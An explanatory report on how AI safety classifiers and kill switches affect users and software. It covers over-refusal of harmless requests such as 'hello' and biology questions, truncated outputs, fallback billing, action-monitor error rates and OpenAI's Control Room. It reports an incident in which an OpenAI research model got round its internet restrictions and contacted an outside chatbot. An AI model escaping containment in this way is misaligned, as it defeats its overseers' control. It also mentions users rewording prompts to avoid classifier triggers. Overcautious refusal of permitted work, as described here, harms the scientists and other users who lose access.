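*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a Claude Code bug report (number 66657) from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare reported that the classifier fired on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where the only message was "hello!", and that the agent switched to Opus 4.8 without a visible notice. The classifier blocked these requests before Fable had written anything.

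According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, this happened in six sessions in a row. Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every message, such as instructions and tool descriptions. Something specific to Famulare's set-up probably contributed, since a fault in the standard text would have blocked nearly everyone. Whatever the cause, rewording the message couldn't have helped.

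AI safety researchers ran into the restrictions too. Thezvi couldn't get Fable to discuss its own system card, though Opus 4.8 could discuss it. One researcher quoted in the same post joked that Fable helped with interpretability, the study of how models work internally, as long as prompts mentioned safety every few words and never used the word "improve". Another described removing all mentions of adversaries and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Thezvi takes such posts as mostly jokes or guesses about what triggers the classifier. The classifier probably affected mathematicians less, since it blocked none of the mathematics questions in the exam-question test.

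These reports show that particular failures happened, but not how often, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Tang and colleagues found the same bias when they searched online for refusals in mental health conversations. This bias matters more for a popular product. With 20 million users, a fault that affects one person in 10,000 still affects 2,000 people, enough to fill a bug tracker. The reports also miss some failures, because some people give up without complaining and others never notice that a weaker model has answered.

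Secondhand accounts add further errors. Silicon Canals reported in an article on the biology blocks that Anthropic's classifiers trigger in more than 95% of sessions, but Anthropic had said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

### Who bears the cost

A monitor with a low average flag rate can still cut off a small group of users completely. If it triggers in 5% of sessions, a group responsible for one session in 20 could lose all access while other users are unaffected.

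When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology. Thezvi tells readers to "enjoy your 95%". That is fair advice to a novelist or an accountant, who probably kept more than 95% of the model's usefulness, but a virologist kept almost none. Everyone benefits if the safeguard prevents a biological attack, but the people who lose the model include scientists working to prevent and treat disease.

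Users affected by these safeguards can also be charged. When a safeguard stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the request and the text already streamed. When it blocks a request before any output, Anthropic normally charges nothing, except in three categories: biology, distillation and frontier model development. It charges for those refusals to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist who submitted 20,000 tokens of notes would pay 20 cents for a refusal, while a security engineer blocked at the same point would pay nothing. If the request falls back to Opus, Anthropic charges for that answer separately and provides a credit.

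People also tend to lose less when they know the system or the subject well. A researcher who knows which words set off a classifier can often rephrase, and an expert may notice a weaker model's mistakes. A nursing student asking about live vaccines is less likely to be able to do either.

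## What a cut-off response does to software and agents

A person who receives half an answer can usually see that something is missing. But much of what language models write goes straight to other software, which may save the half answer or act on it without anyone noticing.

### A stop that looks like a success

Programs call a model over the web, and every reply carries a status code. A code of 200 means success, while codes in the 400s and 500s mean errors. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request or stops an answer midway, the code is still 200, but the `stop_reason` field contains `refusal`. Another field usually names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can be empty, so Anthropic tells programmers to check `stop_reason`.

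Suppose a hospital's software uses a model to turn vaccine leaflets into database records in JSON, a common text format for data. The complete record for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be:

```
{"vaccine": "MMR", "type": "live", "avoid_if": ["pregnancy", "severe immune deficiency"]}
```

After a mid-stream stop, the software might receive only this:

```
{"vaccine": "MMR", "type": "live", "avoid_if": ["pregnancy"
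```

If a monitor stops a model partway through writing JSON, a strict parser rejects the output because the closing brackets are missing. The software logs a formatting error, and an engineer may waste an afternoon rewording the prompt when the monitor caused the failure. A more forgiving parser adds the brackets and saves a valid record that lacks whatever the model had not yet written, such as a warning about immune deficiency. If the model writes one record per line and the stop falls at the end of a line, every record that arrived is valid, so even a strict parser won't detect that the rest are missing.

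Many operators look for problems by counting error codes, but Anthropic warns that this misses refusals. Batch jobs, where a company submits many requests at once and collects the results later, have the same problem because a refused request comes back labelled "succeeded". If 50 of a hospital's 10,000 leaflets set off a classifier, the hospital sees 10,000 successes and no errors. Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't work for batches, so the hospital has to find the 50 refusals and send them to another model itself. All of this applies to both blocks before output and mid-stream stops.

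Software for testing models has a similar problem. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to its Inspect software, a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. Testers can make Inspect treat refusals as errors, but the first refusal then ends the whole test unless they also change other default settings.

After a stop, the flagged text is still in the conversation history, and continuing with it there leads to more refusals. The software therefore also has to remove or reword the turn that caused the stop, or clear the history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is fine for a demonstration but would erase the instructions and earlier results of a long task. Removing one turn loses less, but someone has to work out which turn caused the stop.

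### When a second model finishes the answer

When a second model finishes a streamed answer, Anthropic gives it only the text of the partial answer. The second model doesn't receive the first model's reasoning for that answer or its tool calls, which instruct software to do something, such as run a command.

Suppose the first model has found three errors in a spreadsheet and has written "There are three errors. The first is a duplicated row in" when the classifier fires. The second model has to finish that sentence and find two more errors without the first model's reasoning. If it finds only one more, it may invent another to reach three. Without streaming, the second model starts over and doesn't have to match that opening. Starting over discards more text, but it could produce a better answer.

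Anthropic's guides give no measurements of the quality of answers that one model starts and another finishes. The results from Agents' Last Exam come closest, but they don't separate switches between responses from switches partway through one. A simple, direct test would be to cut off a strong model's answers at random points, have a weaker model continue from the text alone, and compare the results with answers the weaker model wrote from the beginning.

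Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) note in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that software can't read the JSON of a truncated tool call. They advise programmers who continue the conversation with a second model to leave out any reasoning or tool calls from before the switch. Complete calls can also cause problems, because some programs run each call as soon as it arrives. A program may have sent an email before the classifier stopped the response, and the second model, which hasn't seen that call, could send the email again.

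Fallback can also fail because programmers have to request it every time they call the model. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and "regenerate" features often build their own requests without it. Agents that delegate work to other agents have to set it up for each of them. If a helper agent searching for papers gets a refusal and returns nothing, the main agent could conclude that there are no papers on the subject.

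The second model can also be too overloaded to take over, and the user then gets the original refusal. This is most likely when many requests trigger the classifier at the same time, for example when a laboratory processes a large collection of virology papers.

### The price of changing models

Anthropic can store a conversation's processed history in a prompt cache, so the model doesn't have to process it again when the conversation continues. Each cache works with only one model, so after a switch the second model has to process the whole history itself. When Fable 5 launched, storing text in a cache cost 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, depending on how long Anthropic kept it, and reading it back cost a tenth of the normal price. For the cached part of the conversation, switching models would therefore cost 12.5 to 20 times as much as staying with the same one.

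Anthropic refunds this extra cost, but programmers who write their own retry code have to claim the refund. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the refusal includes a one-off voucher code, called a token, which the programmer must send back within five minutes with an otherwise matching request. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* gives the same time limit for Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud. An agent that waits for a person to approve the switch could easily miss that deadline. Refusals in batches don't come with a refund, and neither do refusals from Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model.

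The hospital could also be charged twice for tools that run on Anthropic's servers. If those tools have already finished when the classifier stops the response, the programmer can claim the refund only by having the second model continue the partial answer, which keeps the tools from running again. But a request that requires a fixed output format, such as the vaccine record, doesn't allow continuation. The hospital then loses the refund and, if it retries the request, pays for the tools to run again.

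Customers may also underestimate the total cost. Anthropic charges for some requests that are blocked before any output but not others, depending on the subject. UK AISI warns that Inspect's cost estimates omit these charges when a fallback model answers.

After a switch, Anthropic temporarily sends later requests in the conversation straight to the second model, so customers don't pay for attempts that would probably fail. It recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the text so far. The routing isn't guaranteed, and the first model can return at any time, so a long task may change models more than once. Hyrax notes that these changes can matter legally as well as technically, because a company may not be meeting compliance rules that require a particular model.

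### Stop signals on Azure and Gemini

The signal for a stop varies by company. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, returns either an error or a response with the finish reason `content_filter`, which OpenAI's own interface also uses. Gemini has several finish reasons for stops. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists `SAFETY` for harmful content, `RECITATION` for text that may repeat a source, and `SPII` for sensitive personal information.

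| Service | Block before output | Stop during the response | Partial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Success code with `refusal` | Success code with `refusal` | Kept, but the programmer should discard it unless a second model continues it |
| Azure OpenAI | Error code | Success code with `content_filter` | Streamed text has already reached the program |
| Gemini | A `blockReason` in the reply | A finish reason such as `SAFETY` | The filter clears the text from the blocked response |

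Azure's error code makes an early block easy to notice, but software can mistake a mid-stream stop for a successful response, as it can with Claude. If Azure customers choose to stream text before the filter has checked it, the filter may not flag a passage until about 1,000 characters later.

Clearing the response, as Gemini does, prevents a program from saving half a record, but it also removes useful, harmless text. A program that expects text receives an empty value and may crash if its programmer hasn't planned for that. Clearing the response also can't take back text the program has already streamed to a user. In *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer asks what to do when a document stops partway through. The answer is that it depends on the product, and that the Gemini app does something like erasing the whole response.

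Anthropic's streaming classifiers are always on. Google's adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content have been off by default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, though customers can turn them on and choose the threshold. Customers can't turn off Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. A company that moves from Gemini to Claude may therefore have software that must handle safety stops for the first time.

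### Agents that stop between two actions

A cut-off response can leave an agent's user worse off than before the task began, while a chatbot's user at worst loses an answer. For example, if a classifier stops an agent after it has renamed a function in 25 of the 40 files where it appears, the program no longer runs, even though every edit so far is correct.

Databases avoid this problem with transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. Programmers can use version control to return to the last saved version of their code. But no transaction covers the work of an agent that is stopped after editing a spreadsheet and emailing a supplier but before placing the order.

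Starting again isn't always safe, because the agent may repeat actions it has already carried out. Anthropic's Claude Code faces this problem when a server fails or a connection drops mid-response. If the model has already finished some text or a tool call, Claude Code keeps the finished parts, runs any complete tool calls and continues from their results. It doesn't resend the request, since that could run the same calls twice. If an output filter stops a streamed response before the model has finished thinking or started any text or tool call, there is nothing to repeat, so Claude Code retries once.

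In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a refusal ends the agent's turn and leaves the session idle. Programmers have to check two status fields, because one of them can still contain `end_turn`, the value for an ordinary finish. Software that reads only that field could mark unfinished work, such as a half-renamed function, as complete.

Agents are also more likely than chatbots to encounter text that sets off a classifier, because they read much more material that the user didn't write. LatchBio's biology analyses often stopped after the model had begun its work, possibly because of what was in the data files. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects similar reports from programmers, with cases that involved installing software on devices, routine system audits and strengthening the security of the user's own program. In some cases,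 one block led to blocks on every later message, which fits Anthropic's warning about flagged text that stays in the history. The collection doesn't show how common these failures are.

Sometimes the instructions sent with every request trigger the block. Anthropic has a classifier that detects attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Anthropic warns that a prompt or tool description can trigger this classifier by asking the model to write out its reasoning in a separate field. If the hospital added a "reasoning" field to its vaccine records so that staff could check them, the classifier might block leaflet after leaflet. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and charges even for blocks that occur before any output. The hospital would have to change the field, for example by asking for a short explanation instead.

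### Checks on actions

Some monitors judge an agent's actions instead of its text. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each step. Before Claude Code carries out a proposed action that could do real damage, a classifier checks it. The figures below therefore cover blocked actions, not requests blocked before output or responses stopped midway.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 10,000 real actions from the company's employees. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower second check, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

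At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. If every wrong block ended the session, more than half of such tasks would fail. Auto mode instead gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way to proceed. Anthropic says that a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, and that the agent usually finds another way. Recovery is harder when a monitor stops text, so that kind of monitor needs a much lower error rate to be equally tolerable.

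The limit on repeated blocks can still end a harmless task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, Claude Code shuts it down. If errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would happen in only about one in 80,000 tasks of 200 actions. But an agent whose action is blocked often tries something similar. If each wrong block gave the next attempt a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked too, about 18% of those tasks would reach the limit. That assumption may be too pessimistic, but the chance that an unattended agent is shut down depends on how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

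Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure can't establish either because it combines correct and mistaken blocks. With a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

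The same article reports that among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. More productive programmers may be more likely to adopt auto mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference. Without it, many of these people would have used a system that kept asking for permission. A monitor can make an agent more useful if it replaces a person who had to approve every step, even if the agent would be more useful with no checks.

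Measuring the second effect requires running the same tasks with and without the monitor. The test of agents that plan physical actions included this comparison, and guardrails lowered the completion rate on safe tasks. Anthropic's articles on auto mode don't report a comparable test for coding.

Auto mode does avoid false stops caused by what the agent reads, such as a paper about viruses. Its action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic designed it this way so that attackers couldn't hide instructions to the classifier in that material. A separate monitor scans what the agent reads, and when it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue.

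### Kill switches

In a crude early example from late 2024, users found that ChatGPT's replies broke off with an error message when it was about to write certain personal names, including David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. A filter that looks only for a name can't distinguish between the people who share it, so a teacher with a David Mayer in the class might have been unable to get a complete seating plan. Anyone could also have put the name on a web page to make ChatGPT's summaries of the page fail.

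Newer kill switches stop whole jobs inside AI companies. OpenAI needed one in September 2026, when a research model got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

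The interruption then spread well beyond one job, as OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. TechSpot reported that work would resume once OpenAI had validated its fixes and run more tests in which testers attack the system. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved. A working shutdown would have ended the incident sooner, but it might not have prevented the pause, since OpenAI would still have had to fix the gap in its restrictions.

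In November OpenAI announced a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering training, evaluation and data processing. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, each job needs permission for every request to use a model, and the system refuses the next request once someone has marked the job for termination. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

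At 50 tokens a second, a model could write 1,750 tokens in that time, enough for an agent to start several more actions. The halt can therefore leave files half changed, just as a classifier can. It also applies to whole jobs, so if one of 1,000 agents working under the same job number misbehaved, stopping the job would interrupt the other 999.

If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, it is also designed to refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This makes it harder for a model to escape by disabling Control Room, but every failure interrupts harmless research. If it worked 99.9% of the time, OpenAI's most advanced research would stop for about 43 minutes a month, plus the time to restart each job. OpenAI's public products use separate shutdown controls, so a Control Room failure shouldn't cut off answers to customers. Outsiders don't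 know how often it has stopped harmless jobs or how much work those jobs lost.
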